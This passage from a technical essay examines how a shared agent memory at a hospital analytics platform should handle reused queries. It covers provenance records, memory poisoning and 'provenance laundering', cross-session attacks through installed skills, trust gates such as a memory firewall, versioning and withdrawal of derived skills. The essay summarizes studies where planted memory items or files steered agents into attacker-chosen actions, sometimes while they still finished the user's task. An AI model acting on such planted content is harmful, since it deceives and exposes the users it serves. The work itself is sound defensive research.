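Artifacts will often lack good conditions on their use, so the platform needs a default for new ones. It could keep each artifact private until someone promotes it to the shared store, share everything until someone restricts it, or share everything but ask the later user before relying on a stored choice.

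A rough calculation shows what is at stake. Let $p$ be the chance that the stored query fits a later request. Let $b$ be the time saved by reusing a query that fits, $h$ the time lost to a wrong ranking, and $c$ the time it takes to answer a question. Assume that the agent always copies a shared query, writes a correct one when it has nothing to copy, and gets a clear answer when it asks. Compared with writing a new query each time, the average gains per request are

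$$\text{private: } 0, \qquad \text{shared: } pb - (1-p)h, \qquad \text{asking: } pb - c.$$

Sharing without a question beats privacy only if $p > h/(b+h)$. Asking beats privacy if $c < pb$, and beats plain sharing if $c < (1-p)h$. Suppose reuse saves five minutes, a wrong ranking costs an hour and a question takes one minute. The gains in minutes are then:

| Chance that the query fits | Private | Shared | Asking |
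|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | −53.5 | −0.5 |
| 50% | 0 | −27.5 | +1.5 |
| 95% | 0 | +1.75 | +3.75 |

With these invented figures, plain sharing is better than keeping the query private only if the query fits more than 92% of the time. That threshold depends heavily on how much work reuse saves. In the example OpenAI chose for its data agent, memory saved at least 21 minutes, which would lower the threshold to about 74%. Sharing also looks better on a database where the agent often gets new queries wrong, because a tested query then prevents errors as well as saving time.

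If artifacts are private, analysts can't reuse each other's. In this example, that adds an average of two and a half minutes per request if half of later requests are for patient counts. So and colleagues tried a filter that kept only logins attributed to the current user. It ended the misuse but left the agent with no retrieved memory in 44 to 48 of 60 tasks. The loss can be smaller for queries because a platform can split the record. It can put facts that are true for everyone, such as "Procedures are in the table procedures_icd", in the shared store at once and keep the query private.

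Promotion then becomes the difficult step. MemClaw lets only highly trusted agents move a record to another agent, which Margalit and colleagues argue is too strict for ordinary sharing within a fleet. A looser rule would allow more sharing, but if a reviewer promotes the procedure query without recording that it counts patients, the colleague gets permission to use it without being told when it applies.

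Sharing an artifact until someone objects allows the most reuse, and suits table descriptions and other facts that hold for everyone. It works poorly for the procedure query, because a restriction would come only after someone noticed a wrong ranking, and the colleague has no reason to notice one. DiscernMem can tolerate harmful uses and learn from them because it reruns scored tasks, which the hospital cannot do.

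Asking the colleague takes a minute and lets the platform reuse the saved query. The platform could say, "A saved query counts each patient once. Do you want that, or the total number of uses?" This works only if the record still states what the query counts, so it fails if a sanitizer has already cleaned the record's wording. The platform should also trigger the question whenever a request matches neither list of conditions, since Li, Gong and colleagues found that agents ask too little when left to decide for themselves. For a report that runs overnight with nobody to answer, the platform would have to default to privacy and write a new query.

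No published study compares the three defaults on one store, but for this query asking the colleague seems best, with privacy as the fallback. The agent should save the reply in the colleague's own memory, so it doesn't have to ask the same person twice. If the colleague answers "total uses" and the agent saves that as the meaning of "top procedures" for the whole team, the next analyst who wants patients counted will get the wrong ranking.

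## Provenance: where an artifact came from and what it may authorize

The platform can ask the colleague whether to count patients or uses only if its records show that the saved query counts patients and that it does so because one analyst asked for that. Provenance is the platform's own record of who or what an artifact came from and how it has changed. Nearly all the research on provenance concerns poisoning and how far to trust a source. The hospital has no reason to distrust the first analyst, so defenses against poisoning only partly help with contamination.

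### Why the platform has to keep the record

An agent's notes don't reliably record where information came from, because the agent rewrites them. Suppose it reads a web page that recommends a procedure for setting up monitors, and later condenses the session into a few notes. One note may read "user workflow: follow this procedure for monitor setup". The procedure is unchanged, but it now appears to come from the user instead of the web page.

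Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call this laundering in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*. They had six small language models write notes on scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel and office tasks, but did not tell the models to track sources. In 96% to 100% of the malicious cases, the notes presented outside content as the user's history or as something with similar authority.

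Telling the model to mention its sources did not solve the problem. When readable source notes were the only defense, attacks succeeded in 97% of one set of cases, compared with 87% for ordinary notes. Rewriting can also distort a record when nobody is attacking. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which agents' notes sometimes stated a user's claim more confidently than the user had.

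Estimating trust from the wording has the same weakness. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) shows that a planted note can get a high score just by sounding confident, and therefore caps the score according to the note's origin. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, argues that an item's authority must depend on the origin that a trusted monitor recorded, because rewording the item cannot change its origin. In practice, the platform labels each item by the channel it arrived through, such as the user's keyboard, a web page or a tool.

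### Text filters against poisoned memory

The alternative to checking provenance is to screen the content itself. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested a filter that caught 83% of the hidden instructions in a standard test, then planted 360 records containing plain false statements, such as that a user had 15 playlists when the real number was 20. The filter refused none of them. It could not have caught the playlist error without the correct number to compare against. The false records made up 1.2% of the store and cut the agent's accuracy on a memory benchmark from 85% to 30%.

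Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, got similar results with six current models. A keyword filter made no difference for any of them, because what persisted was the model's own notes. The models were better at rejecting bluntly worded attempts than plainly worded ones. Five of them saved something from a combined 34 of 290 bluntly worded documents, but each saved something from 5 to 37 of 50 plainly worded ones.

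The procedure query is an even harder case because it contains no error to find, whereas someone who knew the user's account could spot the false number of playlists.

### The Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall

In July 2026, Xu and colleagues proposed a defense that ignores how a record is worded when deciding what it may authorize. Each record has six fields:

$$m = (c, s, \tau, h, r, e)$$

Here $c$ is the content, $s$ the source, $\tau$ the level of trust, $h$ the history of changes, and $r$ the risk labels. The field $e$ marks anything derived from outside material. The agent writes only $c$, and the platform fills in the other fields from its own logs, so including the words "user-confirmed" in a note does not raise its level of trust.

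The six levels of trust, from lowest to highest, are unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user confirmed and system. When a trusted tool returns a web page, the output gets the page's lower level, because the tool doesn't make the page trustworthy.

The central rule applies to each claim $q$ on which an action depends, such as the account number for a payment. If $\mathrm{supp}(q)$ is the set of observations that support the claim, then

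$$\mathrm{auth}(q, m) \preceq \min_{o \in \mathrm{supp}(q)} \mathrm{auth}(o).$$

A claim has no more authority than its least trusted source. If a summary combines a user's payment preferences with an account number from an email, the account number is still external. Only a confirmation that the platform itself has logged can raise the number's authority, and it covers one user, target, type of risk and scope.

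Before the agent acts, a gate compares this authority with the risk of the action:

| Action | Lowest level of trust allowed |
|---|---|
| Search or read | External |
| Open a saved workflow or go to an account | User history |
| Send, post, delete, pay or change a password | User confirmed |

The gate is ordinary code, so an attacker can't sway it with persuasive text. It first looks for the records that the agent cites in support of the action. If the agent cites none, the gate matches details such as account numbers and file names against the store. When several records match, it uses the lowest trust level among them, so that an unrelated confirmed record can't increase the authority of an external one.

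Xu and colleagues compared the firewall with text filters. Each cell below gives the share of attacks that succeeded, followed by the share of legitimate actions that went through.

| Defense | Synthetic cases | Cases with indirect wording | Web sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% / 100% | 93% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Content filter | 20% / 50% | 93% / 100% | 30% / 0% |
| Prompt-injection filter | 93% / 100% | 93% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
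| Gate without preserved provenance | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Firewall | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |

The content filter blocked half of the legitimate actions in one set and all of them in another, yet it failed to stop attacks worded indirectly. In a larger test with 3,680 web pages, the prompt-injection filter let 61% of attacks through, while the firewall let none through.

The firewall scored perfectly in tests where every legitimate high-risk action came with a logged confirmation and no malicious one did. A rule that requires a confirmation will always pass such a test if the labels are correct. The scores therefore show only that the software follows its rule and that the rule doesn't depend on wording.

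Xu and colleagues also tested what happens when the labels are wrong. With 20% of the source labels missing, no attack got through, but the share of legitimate actions allowed fell to 81%. Forging 10% of the confirmations let 8.8% of attacks succeed, and labeling 10% of risky actions as reading let 11.2% succeed. The protection is therefore about as reliable as the labels, and So and colleagues found the same dependence when logins were wrongly labeled.

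### Showing a label and enforcing it

Instead of using a gate, a platform could show the labels to the model and rely on its judgment. Motwani compared the two approaches in a simulated back office where an agent handled invoices and contacts over 60 sessions. Outside documents contained 150 planted items per model. The table gives the share of planted items that later caused a wrong action.

| Model | No defense | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
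|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Labels alone were nearly enough for four of the models, but not for Llama or Terra. When both trusted and untrusted entries were available, models that used one chose the trusted entry in all 990 cases. The failures occurred when only untrusted entries were left. The 5% for Llama under enforcement came from a simulated user who approved one in ten bad confirmation requests.

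The planted texts were simple templates, so a determined attacker would probably do better. Even without an attack, enforcement lowered the share of requests that the agent completed correctly without involving the user to 86% for every model, from between 89% and 100%. Much of the drop came from legitimate facts in outside documents, such as a supplier's new bank account, which the user had to confirm once.

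Showing labels without enforcing them could reduce the share even more. For Gemini, it fell from 100% to 70%. The store in that version merged the user's own statements with outside notes on the same subject and gave the result the lower trust level, so the model asked again for things the user had already told it. The enforced version never merged the two. The least-trusted rule works well only if the platform tracks the support for each claim separately.

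### SkillRelayGuard

The firewall protects actions that rely on notes. Agents also leave behind files and database records, which other skills read in later sessions. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (Liao, Pan and colleagues, October 2026) studies attackers who control two skills that a user has installed. One skill gets misleading content into a file during ordinary work. In a later session, which no longer has the earlier conversation, the other skill leads the agent to act on that content. The content may be an instruction, a false fact, or data that the later task is not authorized to use.

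The benchmark has 30 scenarios from ten areas of business, each with two user tasks in separate sessions. Each scenario has nine attacks, which combine the three types of content with three places to introduce it in a skill (the instructions, the code or the bundled files), for a total of 270 cases. Across seven models, the attacks succeeded in 64.7% of 1,890 runs. In 53% of all runs, the agent did what the attacker wanted and also completed the user's tasks, so the user would have seen the work finished as requested.

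Their defense, SkillRelayGuard, works in three steps:

1. After a session, a language model works out which skills influenced which files. For each link it must cite a requirement in the skill, a tool call that carried it out and the resulting content in the file. Ordinary code checks that these citations exist. The system then stores the link, the original task and the file's content hash where the agent can't edit them.
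2. When an agent later reads the file, the system adds this history to its prompt, with a warning that requests inside the file don't extend what the user has authorized.
3. Before the agent carries out an operation through a monitored interface, another model compares the exact request with the current task and the original materials. It gives reasons and advice, but the agent makes the final decision.

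Liao and colleagues tested the full system on three agents, and its separate parts on one of them, Codex CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex.

| Agents | Defense | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | None | 69.5% | 79.6% |
| All three | SkillRelayGuard | 10.9% | 87.5% |
| Codex only | None | 77.4% | 85.6% |
| Codex only | Origin shown on reading | 73.3% | 93.3% |
| Codex only | Review before actions | 25.9% | 95.2% |
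| Codex only | Both | 17.4% | 90.4% |

Showing the agent where a file came from barely reduced the attacks. Most of the reduction came from the review, but the reviewer also had the provenance records, so the experiment doesn't show how well a review would work without them.

Task completion probably rose because some attacks also damage the work. In one case, a file was missing the row for one of six study participants. The agent saw that this conflicted with an instruction to keep all six rows and restored the missing one.

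All 270 cases contained an attack, so the results don't show how the system affects ordinary work. The system added about 92 seconds per case, 40% of the total running time. GPT-5.4 was both the reviewer and the judge of whether an attack had succeeded, so it may make the same mistakes in both roles.

### Provenance in retrieval

A platform can also use provenance earlier, when it decides which records the agent sees. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MAP-Graph*, store memory as a graph that links each record to the sources and earlier records behind it. The system first removes every record that the agent has no permission to read, which is a matter of visibility scope. It ranks the rest by

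$$\mathrm{Score} = s \times \rho,$$

where $s$ is the similarity between record and request and $\rho$ is the trust in the record's ancestry. Trust falls with each rewrite and falls sharply if an ancestor is suspect. An untrusted or poisoned ancestor multiplies it by 0.25, so a record with a similarity of 0.9 ranks level with an otherwise equal clean record at 0.225. Before an action, the system checks trust again. It requires at least 0.30 for an answer, 0.85 for a high-risk action and 0.60 for anything else.

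Wang and colleagues ran 2,700 synthetic tasks on the small model Qwen2.5-7B. With plain similarity search, 28.4% of the tasks ended in an action that should not have gone ahead. The rate fell to 20.8% with a version that checked each record's own labels but not its ancestors, and to 1.5% with MAP-Graph. Most of the reduction came from following the chain of ancestors and checking again before acting. Without the final check, MAP-Graph's rate was 27.0%.

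MAP-Graph reports 95% task success, but this measure accepts any cautious response to a request that should not go ahead, so a system that blocked everything would score 64%. MAP-Graph chose exactly the right response in 72.7% of tasks, compared with 46.4% for the version without ancestors. The benchmark also supplied the trust and permission labels, which a real platform would have to get right by itself.

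Ranking by trust can also exclude good evidence, because a trust label describes the channel a record came through, and true statements can come through untrusted channels such as email. Karunanidhi tested a system that adds a trust term to the similarity score. At its default weight, the term made no measurable difference. A larger weight raised accuracy from 32% to 70% when most of the untrusted records were harmless and the needed evidence came from trusted ones. But when the evidence itself came from untrusted sources, the ranking excluded all of it for all 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4%.

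### Trusted, confirmed and wrong for the colleague

None of these trust checks gives a reason to stop the procedure query. The firewall would assign it high trust because it came from an authenticated employee who accepted the result. The query needs very little trust because it only reads a table, so even a copy from an unknown website, labeled "external", would pass the gate. In MAP-Graph, the query has no suspect ancestors and only has to meet the threshold for an answer. Highly trusted ancestors can also raise a record's rank, which would make the colleague's agent more likely to see the query.

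Lowering the first analyst's trust level would also hold back the query from analysts who do want patients counted.

Trust is a better guide when memory has only one user. If the user of Motwani's back-office agent says which account to pay, the statement is reliable and also shows what that user wants. In a shared store, the first analyst's instruction is just as reliable, but it doesn't show what the colleague wants.

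Lin and colleagues make a related distinction when they discuss Zep Agent Skills, which traces each part of a skill to the runs it was learned from. When a team publishes a skill to another group, those runs show why the agent learned the procedure, but the receiving system must still check whether the new user may run it for the task at hand.

### A provenance record that could help

For contamination, the most useful thing to preserve is the original request, including the clause that made it special. A record for the procedure query might look like this:

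```
artifact:     stored procedure query, version 1
content hash: fingerprint of the SQL text
source user:  first analyst, from the login session
request:      What are the top three procedures?
              For a utilization review, count each patient once.
clause:       "For a utilization review, count each patient once."
effect:       COUNT(DISTINCT subject_id)
confirmed:    by the source user, for this request only
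changes:      none
```

The platform can copy most of this from its logs. A model would have to identify the clause and the code that implements it, and it could make mistakes, so it is worth keeping the full request too. The line about confirmation is deliberately narrow because the first analyst accepted an answer to one question and never approved the query for general use.

Some component then has to compare the clause with the new request, as it would with DiscernMem's lists of when to use and avoid a rule. The colleague's request doesn't address the point, so the platform should still ask.

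Showing the original request to the colleague's agent would probably not be enough. In Yang and colleagues' tests with raw records, the agent could already read the source user's question, including the clause, and most runs still went wrong. Nothing marked the clause as another person's requirement, and the agent ran on GPT-4o, so a clear label and a newer model might do better. But SkillRelayGuard's results suggest that a separate check helps more than extra context.

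With a separate check, the platform could also delete the clause from the record the colleague's agent sees and keep the full request where only the check can read it. The first analyst's request might mention a patient or a confidential project, so the provenance record needs its own access limits.

Users don't state every convention in their requests, so sometimes there is no clause to compare. The rule about skipping messages with links came from the chat agent, so the platform would have to save the exchange in which the user agreed to it. Nobody mentioned units when EHRAgent added up drug doses, so even a perfect log of that conversation would contain nothing to compare. The check must also distinguish conventions, such as "count each patient once", from details the agent should replace, such as "for patient 1234". Otherwise, it would interrupt almost every request with questions.

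No published study appears to have tested whether a record of this kind prevents contamination. Yang and colleagues suggest labeling artifacts with their user, task and scope, but did not test the labels. So and colleagues tested only labeling logins with their owners' names. The experiments with the firewall, SkillRelayGuard and MAP-Graph dealt mainly with attacks, untrusted sources and permissions.

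A test could start with Yang and colleagues' conventions and compare sanitized records with and without the extra check. But in the clinical cases they describe in detail, the source user always states the convention in a clause, which would make the check look better than it is. A fair test would add conventions that nobody stated. It would also include later users who do want the stored rule, to count needless questions and lost reuse.

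## Versions, derived copies and withdrawal

Suppose the colleague reports that the ranking counted patients, and the data team wants to remove the first analyst's query from the shared store. A version system keeps earlier states of stored items instead of overwriting them. But versioning can mean returning a store to an earlier state, proving which version of a program ran, or finding everything that an agent has built from an item. Proving what ran concerns identity, while undoing changes and tracing copies concern recoverability. Most existing systems do only one of these jobs, and the hospital would need all three.

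### Undoing the store or withdrawing one query

Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoMem*, describe a memory system that can return to any earlier state. Whenever the agent saves something, the system adds the change to a log and stores a snapshot of the whole memory. If $e_1, e_2, \dots$ are the changes in order, and version $v_j$ includes everything up to change number $t_j$, its snapshot is

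$$S(v_j) = \mathrm{snap}(\langle e_1, \dots, e_{t_j} \rangle).$$

A pointer marks the version in use, and the agent can read only that version. To undo changes, the system loads an older snapshot, moves the pointer to it and discards later versions. Replaying the log would give the same result, but loading a snapshot is faster.

Users can ask for this in plain words, such as "undo the update about Paris". The system keeps a short description of each change, searches the descriptions by keyword and by meaning, and uses another model to rank the candidates. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, the system picked the intended version 20.5% of the time. On a second benchmark, the reported rate is 33.4% in the results table but 39.4% in the text.

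Restoring a snapshot did help the agent answer as if the later conversation had never happened. With Qwen2.5-7B, the agent scored 38.5 out of 100 on LoCoMo questions, which are scored by overlap with the right answer. It scored 27.1 when it searched an unrestored memory, and 20.6 when it saw the whole history with an instruction to ignore the later part. Removing unwanted records worked better than telling the model to disregard them. But ChronoMem usually picks the wrong version and then discards the later ones, so it shouldn't act on a vague request. It also accepts an exact version number, which would be safer for a hospital.

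The bigger difficulty is that ChronoMem restores everything at once. It keeps a separate memory for each user of an application, so an undo affects only that person. In a shared store, an undo would also remove other people's work. The table shows what happens to four invented entries after the team decides to remove Monday's query.

| Entry | Restore Sunday's store | Delete Monday's query | Withdraw the query and its copies |
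|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: the first analyst's query | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Tuesday: a description of the lab tables | Gone | Kept | Kept |
| Wednesday: a skill built from Monday's query | Gone | Kept | Gone |
| Thursday: a note about dose units | Gone | Kept | Kept |

Restoring the store to Sunday's version removes two useful entries, while deleting Monday's query leaves a skill that still counts patients. Su and colleagues note that a commercial memory service from Google can revert a single memory to an earlier revision. That would keep Tuesday's and Thursday's entries, but someone would still have to find Wednesday's skill.

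Restoring a snapshot can also reverse a withdrawal. If the team withdraws the query on Friday and later restores Thursday's snapshot for an unrelated reason, the query comes back. The platform therefore needs to keep its list of withdrawn items outside the snapshots and reapply it after every restore.

Version numbers also suggest that the newest version is the best, but both ways of counting procedures are current. Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026) found a similar conflict in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* when they refined a skill for PDF files separately on the work of different professions. The refined skills raised results by 11.7 points for project managers and 6.2 for data scientists. When each group used the other's version, results fell by 4.8 to 7.5 points. Replacing either version with the other would therefore have worsened results for one group, and ChronoMem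 supports only a single line of versions.

### Which version ran

Even when a store holds the right version, the agent may run another. *SkillLifeBench* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) demonstrated this with an OpenClaw skill that packages files for publication. The old version also packed the `.git` folder, where version-control software keeps its settings and history. An official update left that folder out.

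After the update, the skill registry listed the new version as active, and a lookup returned it. But a running process can keep a handle (a saved reference to code it loaded earlier), and calls through the old handle still ran the old version. The resulting package contained both the requested document and the file that the update should have kept out, so a check for the document alone would have passed.

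In 36 runs after updates of this kind, the active version always matched the selected one. Yet all 12 runs that reused a handle executed the old code, and six of them caused harm. When the system looked up the code again or compared the handle with the registry before the call, the new version ran every time. The hospital's overnight report could have the same fault if it loaded the procedure query before the team replaced it. To prove what ran, the platform has to hash the code at the moment of the call.

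Zhang and colleagues also tested how well such records help with repairs. They set up 77 cases with faults, including altered code on disk, outdated handles, and approved code with a defect. Each method selected one repair, such as reloading a skill or activating an approved version, and an agent then carried out a fixed task. A recovery counted as successful if the agent produced the useful output without the specified harm.

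The researchers ran 154 evaluations per method across two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B. They ran another 154 without any harmful fault to see how much each method disrupted ordinary work.

| Basis for the repair | Successful recoveries | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Logs and metadata, read by a model | 76 (49.35%) | 120 |
| The same, with execution provenance | 101 (65.58%) | 115 |
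| A fixed rule using hashes and handles | 100 (64.94%) | 120 |
| Full restoration, with no diagnosis | 107 (69.48%) | 117 |

Execution provenance here means the identity of the loaded code, its hash at the time of the call, and the links between handles and code. The hashes mattered most. The model's successes fell from 101 to 85 without the hashes, and to 91 without the handle links. Given the same records, the fixed rule did about as well as the model, so a platform may not need a model to diagnose these faults. A stronger model might get more out of ordinary logs, but Zhang and colleagues ran the recovery study only on the two small models.

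A simpler rule, which restored the approved code whenever a hash was wrong, succeeded 94 times. In 46 evaluations, no hash was wrong, so the rule took no action. In 36 of those, the code was an approved older version with a defect. Full restoration succeeded in 32 of the 46 and the rule in 19, largely because full restoration always installs the newest approved version.

The procedure query resembles these cases because its hash is correct and the first analyst accepted it. But full restoration works only if somebody has already written and approved a better version, and the hospital has no version that is better for everyone.

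### Approval for one version and one use

A platform can at least prevent an old approval from covering new code. Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, describe such a rule at MewDesign, the design software company where they work. Each approval records the approver, the action, the exact version and the permitted scope. If anyone changes the code, the approval lapses. Approval for a test release doesn't cover a public one. The workflow also marks each approval as used so that nobody can apply it twice.

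Pang and colleagues observed one case, in their own company, in which a review led to new code after the team had approved and tested an earlier version. The workflow canceled the approval, and an automated reviewer stopped when it found that the latest test results were also for an earlier version. This single case shows that the rule can work, but not how often it fails.

The hospital could likewise treat the first analyst's acceptance as approval for one version and one request. If an agent changed the query for the colleague, the new code would need its own approval. Even an unchanged query would need new approval, which the colleague could give when the platform prompts them to specify how to count.

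### Skills that outlive their source

Deleting the first analyst's record removes it from the memory store, but a skill that an agent extracted from it remains in a separate library, and the agent can run that skill without reading the record. A search for the record's original text or its hash may also miss the skill, because the code can be different. For example, instead of using `COUNT(DISTINCT subject_id)`, the skill might remove repeated patients and then count the remaining rows.

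*SkillJack* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that harmful skills had 80% persistence after their source records were deleted. Before the deletion, 10 test tasks triggered a harmful skill, and 8 still did afterwards.

Deletion has a similar weakness for facts. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) reports results from AfterDeleteBench, which tested 200 pairs of user profiles. When the system deleted only the record that held a fact, the agent reconstructed the fact in 73.5% of cases, and the fact became active again in 51.0%. Neither happened when the system also removed everything that its records linked to the source. This worked because the links were complete. The benchmark didn't test skills.

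A deleted skill can survive in memory, files, transcripts and tool descriptions, so a search for copies has to cover these as well as the skill library. *OBLIVION* (2026) describes a removal procedure that does this. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out that recovery has to deal with every place where the content could become active again, whereas one working route is enough to prove an attack. Their survey of 683 papers found little evidence on repairing derived items.

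### How far a withdrawal reaches

Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, define the full set of affected items. Let $\Phi$ be the items that somebody withdraws, and let $\mathrm{Anc}(o)$ be everything that item $o$ came from, directly or through other items. The set to remove is

$$\mathrm{Cl}(\Phi) = \Phi \cup \{o : \mathrm{Anc}(o) \cap \Phi \neq \varnothing\}.$$

Tracing each item to its sources is the difficult part. One cautious rule is to list everything that was in the model's prompt when it wrote the item. If the platform sees the whole prompt, the list will include every source, but also many entries that didn't affect the item.

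Suppose a random share $p$ of all messages is withdrawn, and an item has $f$ source messages. The chance of losing the item is

$$1 - (1-p)^f.$$

With $p$ at 1%, that is about 4% for an item with four sources and 63% for one with a hundred. Ameur and colleagues measured the same effect with Qwen2.5-7B. Withdrawing 1% of messages erased 73.0% of the derived memories when the model summarized whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, but only 3.8% when it worked from four messages at a time.

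Much of the lost work can be recovered. In the whole-session version, the agent's question-answering score fell from 27.8 to 13.8 after the withdrawal. The model took 19 minutes to rewrite the lost memories from the surviving messages, and the score returned to 27.9. These were text memories; code would also need testing after a rewrite. Still, a platform that expects withdrawals should build each skill from a few records instead of a month of conversations.

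Tracing only the most likely sources removes fewer items but is riskier. In an earlier run with a smaller model, Ameur and colleagues planted 35 secrets and then withdrew them. The cautious rule removed 526 items and left no trace of the secrets. A rule that linked each memory to the three most similar items in the prompt removed 56 items, but the topics of three secrets remained.

Their system makes withdrawal permanent by encrypting each item with a key that depends on the keys of all its sources. Destroying a source's key makes every item derived from that source unreadable, even in old backups. That suits private data, but for the procedure query, the hospital might prefer to keep a copy that agents can't retrieve, so that it can later work out which reports used the query.

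Keeping a withdrawn copy is safe only if the store checks the copy's status on every read. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested five memory systems with a revoked policy and its replacement. Graphiti returned the revoked policy by default, and mem0 did so after a change to one setting. Both ranked it above the current policy in every scenario, and agents then took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. Zep also returned revoked records and gave applications no way to identify them.

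### Recording what a skill rests on

Removing everything with a link to a withdrawn record can destroy work that doesn't need the record. An older branch of AI developed a more selective method. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, trace it to Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system of 1979, which stores the reasons for each conclusion. Each reason, called a justification, lists the things that together support the conclusion. A conclusion is "in" as long as at least one of its justifications holds, and "out" otherwise. If $\mathcal{J}(k)$ is the set of justifications for $k$, then

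$$k \text{ is in} \iff \text{some } J \in \mathcal{J}(k) \text{ has all its members in}.$$

For a small example, let $R$ be the first analyst's record and $D$ the hospital's official description of its database. An agent has built two skills from $R$. Skill $K_1$ ranks procedures and counts each patient once. Skill $K_2$ finds a patient's procedures by looking in the right table, and the official description alone would justify it. The justifications are

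$$\mathcal{J}(K_1) = \{\{R\}\}, \qquad \mathcal{J}(K_2) = \{\{R\}, \{D\}\}.$$

When the team withdraws $R$, skill $K_1$ has no justification left and goes out. Skill $K_2$ stays in because $D$ still supports it. The encryption scheme would erase both skills, since every key depends on all of an item's sources. Erasing both would be right for privacy, because $K_2$ might contain a patient detail that the agent copied from $R$. For contamination, it would discard a useful skill for no benefit.

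Permissions can work the same way. In an example from *ResidualAuth* (2026), revoking one grant also disables a grant that depended on it, but the agent remains authorized because two other grants are still valid.

Wang and colleagues adapt truth maintenance to agent memory with four levels of validity. A memory that depends on replaced evidence may be marked "needs verification", and the agent can still retrieve it at a lower rank. If several chains of dependence reach the same memory, it takes the worst status that any of them gives it. Under this rule, $K_2$ would need verification despite its support from $D$. On 300 test questions, wrong answers rose from 3 to 11 when status changes no longer spread between memories, but the difference was not statistically significant. The benchmark supplied the links between memories, so the test doesn't show whether a system can find them itself.

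Finding the links is the main obstacle. A log of prompts might show that the model read $R$ and $D$ before writing $K_2$, but not whether $K_2$ needed both or either would have been enough. If it needed both, the justification would be $\{R, D\}$, and withdrawing $R$ would also withdraw $K_2$. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) uses a model to extract justifications from conversations, but the model sees only part of the store and could miss some justifications.

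A more reliable test is to rebuild $K_2$ from $D$ alone and see whether it works. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) sets out a suitable order for this. The system first withdraws all affected items, including skills, and then prepares replacements. It puts a replacement into service only after validating it and anything it depends on. Users lose some skills during the repair, but no agent runs a suspect one.

Support can also look independent when it isn't. Suppose another analyst uses $K_1$ and accepts the ranking, and the agent saves the exchange as record $R_2$. If the platform then lists $R_2$ as a second justification for $K_1$, withdrawing $R$ leaves $K_1$ in place, because $K_1$ and $R_2$ now support each other. Doyle's system excludes such loops by requiring support that traces back to something outside the loop. A platform would similarly have to check that $R_2$ doesn't come from $R$. Otherwise,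 a mistake would become harder to withdraw each time somebody accepted it.

Withdrawing a rule also doesn't establish the opposite rule. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) cites a classical theory of belief change that distinguishes removing a belief from asserting its negation. If the hospital removes "top procedures means counting patients", the store should then have no rule for that phrase.

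Johan de Kleer's 1986 system may suit the hospital better than Doyle's. It labels each conclusion with the sets of assumptions under which it holds, so it can store conclusions from different sets together. Skill $K_1$ would be labelled "count each patient once", and a skill using `COUNT(*)` would be labelled "count every use". The hospital would not need to withdraw either skill, but the colleague would still have to choose between them.

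### What could trigger a withdrawal

Each of these repairs begins after somebody notices a problem, but a contaminated answer often looks plausible, and a finished task is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. In the main tests of SkillLifeBench, agents completed 651 of 840 tasks with altered skills or settings, and in 103 of those 651 they also did the harm the test was designed to detect.

Suppose each person who receives a wrong ranking has a 5% chance of noticing, independently of the others. The hospital would have to wait until 14 people had received one before it became more likely than not that somebody had noticed. On average, the first report would come with the twentieth wrong ranking. If the platform recorded which version of the query produced each ranking, it could use that one report to contact the other 19 people. Belikova and colleagues' test software keeps this kind of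 record by linking every run to the active version of the skill, but SkillLifeBench shows that the platform should record the code that actually ran.

Some triggers don't depend on a complaint. The first analyst could give the rule an end date, such as the last day of the utilization review. A change to the database could suspend every query that reads the affected tables, though this would catch outdated code but not a wrong way of counting. If there were an official definition of "frequent procedure", the platform could also recheck queries that use a different one.

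Searching for those queries by topic would find too many. *TRACE* (2026) handles this with a scanner, which suggests earlier statements that new information might have made invalid, and a verifier, which checks whether the two conflict. In its example, a later conversation about train travel doesn't affect an existing itinerary, but a confirmed change of destination can invalidate a recommendation for the old destination. The method needs new information to start from, and the colleague's question provides none.

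The platform could collect that information by sampling. For perhaps one in twenty reuses, it could compare the stored query with a newly written one and treat any difference the user confirms as a report. No published study appears to have tested sampling as a trigger for withdrawal.

Because any of these signals could be a false alarm, the first response should be easy to reverse. The platform could stop agents from reusing the query automatically and start tracing its copies, without deleting anything. If the query is wrong for everyone, like one that adds doses in different units, the team should withdraw it along with every skill that depends on it alone. The colleague's complaint doesn't show that the procedure query is wrong for everyone, and it is still right for utilization reviews. The better repair is to record that the query doesn't apply to requests for the number of uses, make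 the same change to Wednesday's skill, and ask everyone who received a ranking from either one which count they wanted.

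## Whether sanitization can be extended to code

Instead of withdrawing the procedure query or restricting its use, the data team could clean the code itself, as the sanitizer cleaned the wording around it. Yang and colleagues did not try this, but they predict that it would work for some conventions and fail for others. Their argument runs as follows:

1. To clean a program, a sanitizer has to find the piece of code that carries the convention and remove it.
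2. Semantic and transformation conventions each sit in one such piece. Rounding is a single function call, and taking "recent" to mean "within 7 days" is a single condition.
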